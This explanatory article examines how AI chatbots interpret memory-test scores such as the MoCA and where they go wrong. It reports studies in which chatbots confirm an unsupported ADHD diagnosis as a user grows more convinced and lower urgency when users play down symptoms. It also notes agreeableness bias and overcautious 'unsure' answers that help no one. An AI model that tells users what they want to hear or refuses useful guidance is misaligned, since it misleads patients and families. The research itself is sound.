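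The phrase "early Alzheimer's" is confusing. *Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease* points out that people use "Alzheimer's disease" for a set of symptoms, a biological process, or the combination of the two. To a family, "early Alzheimer's" probably means mild forgetfulness that will get worse. Under the biological definition, the earliest stage has no symptoms, so a low memory score cannot be a sign of it.

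### "Consistent with", "suggestive of" and "cannot exclude"

Taken literally, "consistent with Alzheimer's" means only that someone with Alzheimer's could have produced this result. So could someone with depression, someone who slept badly or someone with nothing wrong.

A result can be consistent with a condition and still make it less likely. The woman's MoCA total of 24, taken alone, does this for MCI.

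"Suggestive of Alzheimer's" is a stronger claim because it requires the result to make the disease more likely. In the invented check-up group, low recall raises the chance of Alzheimer's from 5% to 19%. This nearly fourfold increase would make "suggestive" defensible, even though about four out of five people who received such a report would not have the disease.

"Cannot exclude Alzheimer's" is true of almost everyone, because the biological definition includes people without symptoms, and so even a perfect memory score cannot exclude the disease. The phrase puts the word "Alzheimer's" in the woman's report without giving her any information about her own result.

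Doctors use these phrases too, but they have no agreed standard for how much certainty each one expresses. One doctor may write "consistent with" about an almost certain diagnosis, and another may write it about a mere possibility. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people assign very different numbers to the same expression of probability. A patient who has never seen such a report has even less basis for judging how likely the diagnosis is.

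*Modernizing diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* notes that after 1984, people often ignored the distinction between "probable" and "definite" disease, and patients received an Alzheimer's diagnosis based on symptoms alone. If people ignored a formal distinction in published criteria, a worried family is unlikely to preserve the difference between "consistent with" and "has". Bruno Dubois, first author of the International Working Group's recommendations, told MDedge that clinicians should be "very careful" about using the word "Alzheimer's" for people with abnormal biomarkers but normal thinking. The woman's report uses the word without any biomarker result.

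One way to test such a phrase is to replace the disease with another explanation. "Consistent with poor sleep" would be just as true of her score, but few people would think it worth including in a report.

### What changes when AI can ask questions

AI systems can now diagnose some difficult cases better than doctors, so it may seem overcautious to object when one names a disease. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced new results for MAI-DxO, a system that organizes a language model's work on a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases,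 it reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians.

The models were general-purpose. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from better models rather than from how Microsoft organized them. The physicians were generalists, while in practice specialists or teams would handle many of these cases. Even so, the results are strong evidence that current models have the medical knowledge to diagnose well.

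But MAI-DxO could gather information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. It started with two or three sentences about a patient. At each step it could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model held the full case file and revealed only what the system asked for.

One model played five roles within MAI-DxO. One role kept a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chose tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The remaining roles monitored costs and checked the output. The system committed to an answer only when its certainty passed a threshold.

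Without Microsoft's system, models that ordered few tests were right 30% to 50% of the time, while those that ordered many were right 70% to 79%. Part of the gap arose because stronger models also ordered more tests, but MAI-DxO's accuracy also fell when the researchers gave it smaller budgets for tests. Nori and colleagues conclude that gathering information "remains crucial for diagnosis even for the most advanced AI systems".

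In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. When OpenAI's o3 was used alone, its working hypothesis was antibiotic toxicity. It ordered a brain scan and other tests and reached the wrong diagnosis, at an estimated cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, a single question about whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer led to a confirmatory blood test and the correct diagnosis, for $795.

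A model that writes a report from two memory scores has to commit to an interpretation at the first step. A doctor who had only those scores could not diagnose the woman either. The journal cases included no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. That rate matters a great deal after a routine check-up, where most people who screen positive may be unimpaired.

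A better-designed chatbot could ask about the woman's daily life, mood, medicines, hearing and first language before writing a report. It could also ask for her recognition score and any earlier MoCA results, and wait to name the disease until someone had checked the other explanations and, where needed, tested for biomarkers.

Specific questions may work better than open conversation. In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026) gave models the text of chatbot interviews with Americans aged 55 and over. They told the models to predict whether each person believed their cognition was declining, and not to diagnose anyone. The best text-based method was right for 23 of the 31 people in the final test, while always answering "no" would have been right for 20. Predictions from structured questionnaires, short cognitive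 tasks and personality measures were more accurate. Some of that advantage probably came from questionnaires that asked directly about memory changes, which is close to what the models had to predict.

Asking questions is also less reliable when the patient has memory problems. In Microsoft's simulation, the answers came from a complete case file, but the woman may not remember when her difficulties began or that she missed two bills last month. The system would need to hear from a relative as well. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

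## Overreach: what leads models to claim more than the scores show

The invented report repeats the woman's scores correctly, and its suggestion of Alzheimer's disease could be right, but two memory scores are not enough to support it. Overreach is a claim that is stronger or more specific than the supplied evidence justifies, even if the claim is true.

A report overreaches when it draws too strong a conclusion from the scores. It can do this even if it reports the scores correctly and invents nothing. Saying that a patient's score of 24 is above the cut-off of 26 is a factual error, and adding "her daughter reports two years of decline" when nobody supplied that information is invention.

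Suppose a full assessment later finds that the woman has Alzheimer's. The report would be correct, but the model could have written the same text for another woman with the same age, schooling and scores whose only problem was poor sleep.

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that implies more than the available evidence justifies. They point out that such an explanation can be fluent, cautious and plausible. Someone who checks it for false statements may find none.

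### A test for each line

One way to find overreach is to check whether each sentence can be justified from the supplied facts and general medical knowledge, such as a published cut-off, without guessing anything else about the person.

| Line in the invented report | Still justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and schooling | Yes | They repeat the input |
| "MoCA 24/30, below the cut-off of 26" | Yes | It holds with or without the extra point for schooling |
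| Delayed recall of 1/5 and 4/15 | Yes | They repeat the input |
| "Mild cognitive impairment" | No | It requires evidence of decline and information about her daily life |
| "mainly affecting memory" | Only as a description of her scores | She lost four of her six points on recall, but poor hearing could be the cause |
| "HIGH risk of progression to dementia" | No | It depends on the impairment label and has no time span |
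| "marked weakness in delayed recall" | No | Many healthy people forget most of the MoCA's five words, and the word list needs norms |
| "consistent with early Alzheimer's disease" | Literally yes, but not as most readers would take it | Almost any memory score is consistent with the disease |
| "Evaluation by a neurologist, including brain imaging" | In part | Her recall justifies an assessment, but a family doctor could decide whether she needs a neurologist |

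Applying the test for overreach to a phrase like "consistent with" takes judgement. The test is only useful if it covers what a reader is likely to conclude, and people can disagree about that. When two members of Zhu's team checked 100 explanations against a detailed list of questions, they agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach.

### The closest studies of whole reports

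Nobody appears to have published a study that gives current models MoCA or word-list scores and grades every claim in the resulting reports. The review by Adiniaev and colleagues does not include one.

Kang and colleagues come closest, with the Hong Kong system that turns test answers into reports. Besides the HIGH-risk report, they printed one for a person whose scores were almost all good. This person recalled seven of the 16 words after each delay, about average for their age and schooling, and named 24 animals in a minute. On the spoken MoCA tasks, the person lost only one point, on the task of explaining what two things have in common.

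The report rates all four abilities as normal, then adds a MODERATE risk level and "possible mild cognitive changes". It concludes that the person "has not yet met the diagnostic criteria for Alzheimer's disease", where "yet" suggests that they eventually will. Kang and colleagues present this report as an example of the model not giving too much weight to one mistake. That description fits the section on executive function, but nothing in the scores explains the risk level.

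In two related studies, people with clinical training judged reports, though not reports written from screening scores. *DiagnoLLM* (2025) used one model to predict Alzheimer's from data such as genes, blood tests and sleep, and a language model to explain the prediction. Three raters scored 60 explanations. All of them matched the prediction, but only 45% mentioned the key features behind it, and fewer than 20% reasoned clearly from the evidence to the conclusion.

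The results were better in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), which tested reports based on speech. Two family doctors found that the reports closely matched each person's speech markers, and they agreed on 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the reports were not generic, but weaker evidence about overreach, because a report can describe someone's speech accurately and still conclude too much from it.

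### When the user becomes more convinced

The best evidence on current chatbots concerns a different condition, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to adults who wonder whether they have ADHD. Poor concentration, like poor recall, has many possible causes. Qin and colleagues cite primary-care figures showing that only about 12% to 22% of people who screened positive on a common ADHD questionnaire had the disorder.

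The researchers wrote 24 scenarios. Each began with a short complaint, such as putting off boring tasks, and continued for four more steps in two versions. In one version, the user added clinical facts, such as whether the problem went back to childhood or affected more than one part of life. Depending on the scenario, these facts made ADHD more likely, left the question open or pointed to another cause, such as lack of sleep.

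In the other version, the user added only a stronger conviction that they had ADHD. They mentioned a positive online screening result, said they recognized themselves in online posts about the disorder, became more certain, and finally asked the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis.

In July and August 2026, Qin and colleagues ran every step twice on ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, collecting 1,440 answers. Two trained raters looked for "diagnostic boundary failures", answers that conveyed more certainty about the diagnosis than the information so far supported. For example, an answer failed if it treated a positive screen as a diagnosis, or if it kept ADHD as the explanation even though the user had described a clear alternative.

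| Chatbot | Failures when clinical evidence grew | Failures when the user's conviction grew |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| Doubao | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| All three | 9.6% | 22.2% |

The averages include the opening message, which was the same in both versions and led to failures 9% to 10% of the time. By the fifth step, the failure rate was 38.2% with the convinced user and 11.8% with the user who supplied facts. The rate with the convinced user had already reached 29.2% one step earlier, so the final request for confirmation does not explain the whole increase.

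When the new facts pointed to another cause, the chatbots' typical answer changed from ADHD being possible to ADHD being unlikely, so they did not simply favour ADHD whatever the user wrote.

It is less clear that conviction itself caused the failures. By the last step, the convinced user had written an average of 106 words and mentioned ADHD about six times, while the other user had written an average of 67 words and mentioned it once, so repetition may explain part of the effect. The study also did not test how a chatbot's earlier answers might influence later ones, because each answer came from a new chat that contained only the user's messages.

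The exact rates also deserve some caution. The raters judged that 48 of the 144 answers to the convinced user's final request confirmed ADHD without support. But the percentages for handling that request appropriately add up to 120 answers, so at least 24 answers must have received both judgments.

Even so, the pattern is a concern for cognitive reports because worried relatives may request them. If the woman's daughter types "I'm sure this is Alzheimer's, please write it up", her conviction adds no evidence.

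### Explaining a low number

Models also overreach when nobody pushes them towards an answer. Zhu and colleagues gave three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, phone and wearable data from American college students. They picked days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's usual level, and asked the models what might have contributed. Writing a cognitive report is a similar task, because the model must interpret a few numbers, at least one of them low.

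The models wrote 14,922 explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each one by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about overreach:

- Three concern causes, such as whether the explanation names one that the data do not support.
- Three concern missing information, such as whether it treats a gap in the data as a sign that all was normal.
- Three concern confidence, such as whether it presents a guess as established.
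- Four concern the order and timing of events.
- Three concern diagnosis: whether it infers a medical condition, infers a state of mind, or escalates clinically.

Clinical escalation means presenting an unusual day as a serious clinical or personal problem without evidence to justify it. The HIGH risk level in the invented report similarly makes a low memory score seem more serious than the evidence justifies.

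The overreach score is the share of the 16 questions answered yes. With the less restrictive of two sets of instructions, the average score was between 0.14 and 0.17 in each of the three datasets, or two to three kinds of overreach per explanation. Unsupported causes were the most common kind. Between 30% and 39% of the questions about them were answered yes, compared with 17% to 22% of the questions about diagnosis. The models almost never got the order of events wrong.

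In one case, the data contained a value of 25.67 hours of sleep in a day, labelled as poor sleep. This value is impossible, but GPT-5-nano still suggested possible explanations.

More information did not reliably help. In one dataset, the score stayed at about 0.17 as the researchers added phone use and then class schedules and deadlines. In the other two datasets, it fell. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra details can suggest a plausible story without showing that it is true. A deadline makes stress an obvious explanation for a bad night, even if the student was not stressed. Similarly, a model that learns the woman was recently widowed might attribute her score to grief instead of Alzheimer's, with no better evidence.

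Stricter instructions helped more. The researchers told the models to use only the listed evidence, avoid naming causes they could not trace to that evidence, and acknowledge gaps. Average scores fell by 37% to 42% across the three datasets. GPT-5-nano's scores fell by about 60%, but Qwen's fell by only 6% to 18%.

The stricter instructions also recommended hedged phrases for weak evidence. One of these, "is consistent with", is the same phrase that introduces Alzheimer's in the invented report. Zhu and colleagues warn that hedging is not enough, because "may suggest stress" still overreaches if there is no evidence of stress.

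Larger models may behave differently. The scores also depend on Claude's judgement, and the human check measured how well two researchers agreed with each other, so it does not show how accurate Claude's marking was.

### Wording written into the instructions

Some overreach comes from the people who design the report. In *Retinal OCTA Phenotyping with LLM Reporting for Alzheimer's Disease*, Dutta, Maliha and Kabir (2026) had GPT, Gemini and Llama models write reports from retinal blood vessel measurements, which some studies have linked to Alzheimer's. The reports covered nine people whose diagnoses were not in the dataset, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them had the disease.

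The instructions required the phrase "AD-consistent vascular phenotype" and banned "suggestive of AD", "healthy" and "normal". Each report had to end with a statement that it was not a diagnosis. Under these rules, a model could connect someone's eyes with Alzheimer's but could not describe anyone as normal.

A measurement counted as below average if it was more than half a standard deviation below the mean of the same nine people, so some of them were likely to have below-average results even if all nine were healthy.

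Dutta and colleagues rated the reports for diagnostic caution on a five-point scale, apparently using a language model to do the scoring. The three models averaged between 3.33 and 3.56. With nine reports per model, the highest and lowest differ by only two points in total, which is too little to show which model was more careful. The scale measures whether the language is suitably non-diagnostic, so a carefully worded report could score well even if it names a disease without enough evidence.

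### What seems to trigger overreach

The form a model has to fill in may matter as much as the wording. Kang and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one, in which the same model read test transcripts and filled in a fixed form with fields for risk factors, protective factors, a confidence score and a true-or-false answer on whether Alzheimer's was likely. In the printed example, a 70-year-old woman who had never been to school recalled no words and made mistakes on other tasks. The model answered "true", with a confidence of 0.85.

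She may well have needed an assessment, but the form had no option for "unclear". The simpler system's published results imply that it flagged 35 of the 68 people in the test group, and that 15 of those 35 were healthy. Kang and colleagues did not test the same system without the form, so their results don't show how many of these false alarms the form caused.

*Cerebra* (2026), which describes a system for assessing dementia risk, includes a prompt that combines a similar form with a specialist role. It instructs the model to act as a clinician who specializes in diagnosing dementia and to return a probability and a positive or negative label. The prompt defines the probability as the risk of future dementia, but its scale describes 0.6 as "very likely dementia now". A reader who saw only "0.6" would not know whether it referred to future risk or current dementia.

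Giving a model a specialist role might lead it to write more like someone who has examined the patient, since specialists' reports usually follow an examination and often contain a firm conclusion.

Missing context can make ordinary behaviour look like a symptom. *CogBench* (2025) describes a woman who scored 26 on the MoCA and whom clinicians had judged cognitively normal. A model given only a transcript of her speech interpreted "incoherent language and grammatical errors" as signs of Alzheimer's. Her dropped subjects and vague pronouns were normal in conversation for someone of her age and education, but the model treated even her use of "that thing" as evidence of disordered thinking. Her test scores would have counted against this interpretation, since she had recalled four of the MoCA's five words.

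The evidence for these triggers varies in strength, and none of it comes from an experiment on reports written from cognitive scores.

| Possible trigger | Shown by experiment or inferred? |
|---|---|
| A convinced user | Shown for ADHD by Qin and colleagues, though repetition may have contributed |
| Loose instructions | Shown for sensor data by Zhu and colleagues, with large differences between models |
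| Missing context | Mixed: extra data reduced overreach in two of Zhu and colleagues' three datasets, and the *CogBench* case is a single example |
| A "diagnosis" or "risk" field | Inferred from the forms and reports that Kang and colleagues printed |
| A specialist role | Inferred from the wording of prompts such as the one in *Cerebra* |

A form can also make it easier to leave the diagnosis open. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a template for psychiatric interviews that begins with whether there is enough information. It separates symptoms the patient denied from symptoms nobody asked about, and ends with a list of up to three possible diagnoses, which the model can leave empty. In the woman's case, low mood would appear as "not assessed", and the list could stay empty.

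### What a false alarm can do

Researchers know much less about the harm overreaching reports cause than about how often models overreach. Qin and colleagues used invented users, so they could not measure what people do after reading an unsupported diagnosis. They argue that such a diagnosis could lead people to dismiss other explanations and expect a doctor to confirm what they already believe. In the woman's case, this might mean nobody asks about her sleeping tablets.

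Unnecessary tests are the easiest harm to estimate. If everyone who screened positive in the earlier check-up example were referred to a neurologist, as the invented report recommends, 360 of the 450 people referred would have no impairment. Some of those 360 might still benefit, for instance if the visit revealed depression. Others would worry for weeks and have a brain scan, which sometimes reveals harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests.

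The words "early Alzheimer's" are likely to cause distress, and a later all-clear may not remove it completely. The woman's family might persuade her to stop driving, which could leave her isolated if she lives far from shops and friends. In Britain, drivers have to tell the licensing agency if they have dementia, and a frightened family may not realise that a chatbot's interpretation is not a diagnosis.

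A younger person might retire early or tell an employer about a disease they do not have. They could also have trouble with insurance if a doctor copied the label into their medical record. American long-term care insurers, for example, can reject applicants with a history of cognitive impairment. These consequences are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often model-written reports lead to them.

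### The case against too much caution

A report could avoid overreach entirely by listing the scores and saying that only a doctor can interpret them. It would score zero, the best possible result, on Zhu and colleagues' checklist, but it would add little for the woman's family, who already had the scores. Zhu and colleagues accept that an explanation can stay within the evidence without being useful or complete.

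Caution can also make a model unhelpful. In an older study of picture descriptions that Omidi and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 could answer "Alzheimer's", "normal" or "unsure". It answered "unsure" for 57% of the recordings from people with Alzheimer's with one set of instructions and for 51% with another. That may have been reasonable given only a short description of a picture, but a screening method that did this would give no guidance to more than half of the people with the disease.

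Qin and colleagues also argue against chatbots being too defensive. A conversation with a chatbot may be where someone first recognizes a problem that others have overlooked. Sending everyone to a specialist is unrealistic where appointments are expensive or hard to get, and it does not help people judge whether they need an appointment. Qin and colleagues want chatbots to recommend an assessment more firmly as the evidence grows, without treating the diagnosis as settled.

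The study's results suggest that overreaching answers are not more useful in practice. As the user became more convinced, the rate at which chatbots recommended a suitable next step fell from 84% to 68%, while unsupported diagnoses became more common. When the user supplied clinical facts instead, that rate rose slightly, from 83% to 88%.

A report about the woman can be helpful without going beyond her scores. It could explain that poor recall has several possible causes, including poor sleep, depression and early Alzheimer's, and list what her doctor would need to know to tell them apart. It could also include the sentence "She should see her doctor about her memory," which is as firm as anything in the invented report and is justified by her scores.

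## False reassurance: when the report says all is well

A report can also make too little of someone's difficulties. Take a second invented case, a retired professor of 70 who scores 27 out of 30 on the MoCA. His daughter has noticed a decline over the past year. He repeats questions, has paid one bill twice and has started making rude remarks to the neighbours. She types in his score and what she has seen, and gets back this paragraph, also invented:

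> Impression: Normal cognition. The MoCA score of 27/30 is above the cut-off of 26 and indicates healthy brain function. Occasional forgetfulness is common at this age and may reflect stress or adjustment to retirement. No further assessment is needed.

Three separate things may have gone wrong:

- The test may have missed an impairment.
- The report treats a score above the cut-off as proof of health.
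- The model offers a harmless explanation for changes that would worry a doctor.

The last sentence of the paragraph would be wrong even if he turned out to be healthy, because a year of decline that a relative has noticed is reason enough for an assessment.

### How often a pass is wrong

The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative screen who do not have the condition:

negative predictive value = [specificity × (1 − base rate)] / [specificity × (1 − base rate) + (1 − sensitivity) × base rate]

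The table shows how many of the 1,000 people from the earlier example passed a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People with impairment who pass | 10 | 50 |
| People without impairment who pass | 540 | 300 |
| Everyone who passes | 550 | 350 |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 86% |
| Share of people who pass but are impaired | 2% | 14% |

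At a routine check-up, telling everyone who passes the screening test that they are probably fine would be right 98% of the time, largely because 90% of the people tested have no impairment. In a clinic where half of the patients are impaired, the same message would be wrong for one in seven of those who pass. In the Costa Rican memory clinic that Boza and colleagues studied, where 71% of patients had MCI or mild dementia, it would be wrong for 29% of those who pass.

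Given the daughter's account, the professor is closer to the clinic patients than to the people at the check-up. Panegyres and colleagues cite research in which questioning a relative was more sensitive than the Mini-Mental at detecting dementia, particularly in the early stages. A model that ignores her account and relies on the score may therefore discard the better evidence.

### Why 27 may be low for him

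The professor's score looks fine compared with other people's. Even college graduates under 40 in the Framingham study averaged 26.28 on the MoCA. But nobody knows what he would have scored ten years ago, and the test may not have been hard enough to show a decline.

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate able people from very able ones, so their scores bunch at the top. On a longer MoCA with harder questions and no upper limit, he might once have scored 36 and now score 27, a nine-point loss of ability. On the real MoCA, which has a maximum of 30, his score would fall by only three points, from 30 to 27. With the reliability of 0.85 assumed earlier, chance alone could explain a three-point fall.

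The MoCA adds a point for people with less schooling but doesn't adjust scores for highly educated people. Panegyres and colleagues warn that a fixed cut-off on the Mini-Mental can miss impairment in this group. The MoCA is harder, so the problem should be smaller, though it won't disappear.

High prior ability also makes the figures in the table less reliable, because a sensitivity of 0.90 is an average over many kinds of people. To use an invented figure, suppose the test catches only 70% of impaired people with backgrounds like his. At a base rate of 50%, 150 impaired people would pass alongside 300 healthy ones, so a third of those who passed would be impaired.

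He also took the test only once. The 95% interval around a score of 27 runs from about 24.7 to 29.3, so he might have failed on another day. If he had taken the same version a few months earlier, or practised on an app, familiarity could have added a point or two and hidden a real loss of the same size.

### What the MoCA barely tests

The rude remarks may be the most important detail the daughter typed, because frontotemporal dementia often begins with apathy, poor judgement, personality changes or trouble with language. According to Panegyres and colleagues, the disease tends to spare memory and drawing, which together account for nine of the MoCA's 30 points. Another six come from knowing the date and place. The test doesn't measure tact or whether someone would give his savings to a stranger.

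Other dementias can also start with symptoms the test doesn't measure. Dementia with Lewy bodies may first appear as visual hallucinations or disturbed sleep, and vascular dementia as apathy or falls. A relative is likely to notice these symptoms before a ten-minute test detects a problem.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, suggests doctors consider full neuropsychological testing when it is unclear whether someone is impaired. Those tests take much longer and include harder tasks, so they suit someone like the professor. NICE also tells doctors not to rule out frontotemporal dementia because of a normal brain scan. A good MoCA score followed by a clear scan would still leave his change in behaviour unexplained.

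### From "above the cut-off" to "healthy"

NICE tells clinicians not to rule out dementia solely because someone scores normally on a cognitive test, and NHS Scotland's *Identification and assessment of suspected dementia* also warns against relying on test scores alone.

Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots call someone healthy based on a passing MoCA score. Kang and colleagues printed only one report on a good performance, and in it the model made the opposite mistake, adding a moderate risk level. There is some evidence, however, on how a chatbot uses normal results from other medical tests.

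*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, producing 960 answers in total. Half of the cases included measurements such as blood results, and the other half gave only symptoms and history.

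Including measurements mostly improved the tool's advice. Among people who could safely stay at home, the advice was right 95% of the time with measurements and 34% without them. In emergencies, the tool understated the urgency more often with measurements (56%) than without (47%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In a case closer to the professor's, a young man described suicidal thoughts. None of the tool's 16 answers came with a message about crisis support when the case included normal blood results, but all 16 did when the researchers removed those results. Blood tests cannot rule out a risk of suicide, just as a MoCA score cannot rule out a change in personality. But the tool's advice on how soon he should see someone stayed the same, and the crisis message also appeared inconsistently in other cases, so the normal results may not fully explain the difference.

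### Harmless explanations for worrying changes

"Stress or adjustment to retirement" might explain the professor's year, but nothing in the input favours it over a disease. GPT-4.1-nano showed the same tendency when it chose depression in Nazzal's invented cases.

The closest large test of this tendency concerns depression in old age. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini 3.5 Flash and Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) 90 questions in July 2026, written as if by older people or their relatives. A third of the questions described emergencies, and 15 were about telling depression apart from cognitive impairment, delirium and other conditions.

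Two psychiatrists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a third settled important disagreements. An acceptable answer had to be accurate and safe, recommend acting with enough urgency, and recognise the warning signs that determined what to do.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all 90 questions | 79% | 72% | 60% |
| Acceptable answers, 15 questions on cognitive impairment and delirium | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
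| Too little urgency, all questions | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Too much urgency, all questions | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| Too little urgency, 30 emergencies | 17% | 27% | 37% |

Across all the questions, the chatbots understated urgency somewhat more often than they overstated it. Their errors on emergencies aren't evidence of a preference for reassurance, because an answer can't overstate the urgency of an emergency. But the chatbots did miss some emergencies, which are the cases where delay matters most.

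Xiao and colleagues do not report separately how often the chatbots recognised cognitive change, but they list failure to consider delirium or sudden physical illness among the recurring serious errors. The chatbots' low scores on the 15 cognitive questions may partly reflect how many of those questions were high-risk, since the researchers did not balance risk within each topic.

When the researchers repeated 30 of the questions about a week later, 10% of ChatGPT's pairs of answers differed in a way that could change what someone did, compared with 17% for Gemini and 27% for Doubao. A relative who asks only once can't know whether asking again would produce different advice.

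The patients in this benchmark resemble those who get cognitive reports, but the task is different. The questions described symptoms in words and included no test scores to interpret, and the chatbots could not ask anything before the psychiatrists graded their answers.

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic et al., 2025) is less closely related because it covers personality disorders rather than cognitive screening, but it tested directly whether models avoid a diagnosis. The study gave 16 models and model variants the life stories of seven Polish people, six of whom had a personality disorder. Each model read every story three times, so it had 18 chances to call someone with a disorder healthy. GPT-4o did so 10 times, GPT-4.1 five times and the GPT-5 variants two or three times each. Six human experts, who read each story once, made the same mistake in 4 of 36 readings.

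Drożdż and colleagues call this a "depathologizing bias" in the GPT family. They suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them reluctant to apply a stigmatising label to the person telling the story. However, the GPT-5 variants erred in 11% to 17% of their opportunities and the experts in 11%, so the bias had largely disappeared in the newer models. The models as a group also diagnosed borderline personality disorder too often, which does not fit a general reluctance to diagnose. The study used seven stories and no test scores, so it is a reason to check for such a bias in cognitive reports but not evidence that one exists there.

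### When someone plays the symptoms down

People with memory problems often insist that nothing is wrong. If the professor takes over the keyboard and types "my daughter worries too much", he adds no clinical information, but the advice may change.

*SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma, using simulated patients. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child, but they lowered the urgency and closed the conversation when the simulated user played down the symptoms without adding any facts. In a version for Kenya, the chatbots at first maintained the urgency in only two of nine scenarios. After the developers revised the system, the versions based on ChatGPT and MedGemma maintained it every time, so designers can correct this fault once they test for it.

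Ramaswamy and colleagues found a weaker effect. In borderline cases, where either of two levels of urgency was acceptable, comments from family or friends who made light of the symptoms raised the share of altered recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the altered recommendations were still acceptable.

### How well newer models judge urgency

In the ChatGPT Health study, the tool understated the urgency in 33 of 64 answers to emergencies (52%). In an asthma case, it identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the professor's report, a model could similarly discount a warning sign because of a good MoCA score.

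The 52% figure, however, is a poor guide to current models. It rests on two medical conditions, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same emergencies on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The error rate was 17% with the original instructions and 50% when patients wrote naturally and the models answered in their own words. It was 21% when the models had to answer those natural messages with a single letter. Every answer in the models' own words that was counted as a miss still advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, usually the same day, and many included advice on when to go to hospital instead.

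Models tested in August 2026 did better still. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models recognised 93% to 100% of emergencies, even though some cases included misleading reassurance. Of the 900 answers, 3.1% contained dangerous errors.

For memory complaints, the more relevant choice is usually between a routine appointment and waiting at home, and the models were less reliable at making it. When a case called for a routine appointment, they recommended something else 12% to 21% of the time. They rarely sent non-emergencies to hospital, so most of these errors must have been advice to stay at home. They also made the opposite mistake, giving the wrong advice in 12% to 48% of answers about people who could safely stay at home.

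Models often answer before they know enough. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations in which the right step was sometimes to ask for more information. With brief instructions to be safe and practical, the models asked only 33.5% of the time when they needed to. They often recommended care too early instead, so failing to ask does not always lead to reassurance.

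*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that models treat unmentioned symptoms as absent. It cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which researchers cut the patient's history to a fifth of its full detail. The share of answers in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5% to 14%. If the professor's daughter had typed in the score alone, a model might likewise have taken her silence about his behaviour to mean that it had not changed.

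### What a delay can cost

The clearest harm is missing a treatable cause, such as delirium or medication side effects. Panegyres and colleagues also tell doctors to consider a tumour or a bleed between the skull and the brain when someone has morning headaches or weakness on one side. If the professor has a slow bleed after a fall, "no further assessment is needed" could be dangerous advice.

A family can also lose time to plan. The professor can choose who will manage his money and medical decisions only while he can still understand that choice. Panegyres and colleagues give this as a main reason for early assessment, and NICE recommends early discussions about power of attorney and future care. Meanwhile, he may keep driving or keep paying bills twice.

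When Panegyres and colleagues wrote in 2016, no drug could slow Alzheimer's disease, but American regulators have since approved lecanemab and donanemab for people with MCI or mild dementia. Both drugs remove amyloid and modestly slow decline. Someone with Alzheimer's who spends two years believing that all is well may become too impaired to start either one.

These harms are inferred from what doctors know about the diseases. No study seems to have followed people whom a chatbot wrongly reassured, so nobody knows how many delay seeing a doctor or for how long. The case for urgency is also weaker for people with no symptoms, because NICE advises against searching for unsuspected dementia outside clinical trials and false alarms also cause harm.

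### What a "normal" paragraph should contain

A better paragraph for the professor might read:

> His MoCA score of 27/30 is above the cut-off of 26, so this test did not detect an impairment. It can miss a decline in someone who started from a high level, and it does not measure changes in behaviour. The changes his daughter has seen over the past year are a reason to see his doctor in the next few weeks, whatever the score. She should go with him if he agrees, and bring a list of his medicines and any earlier test results. If he becomes confused over hours or days, he needs medical help that day.

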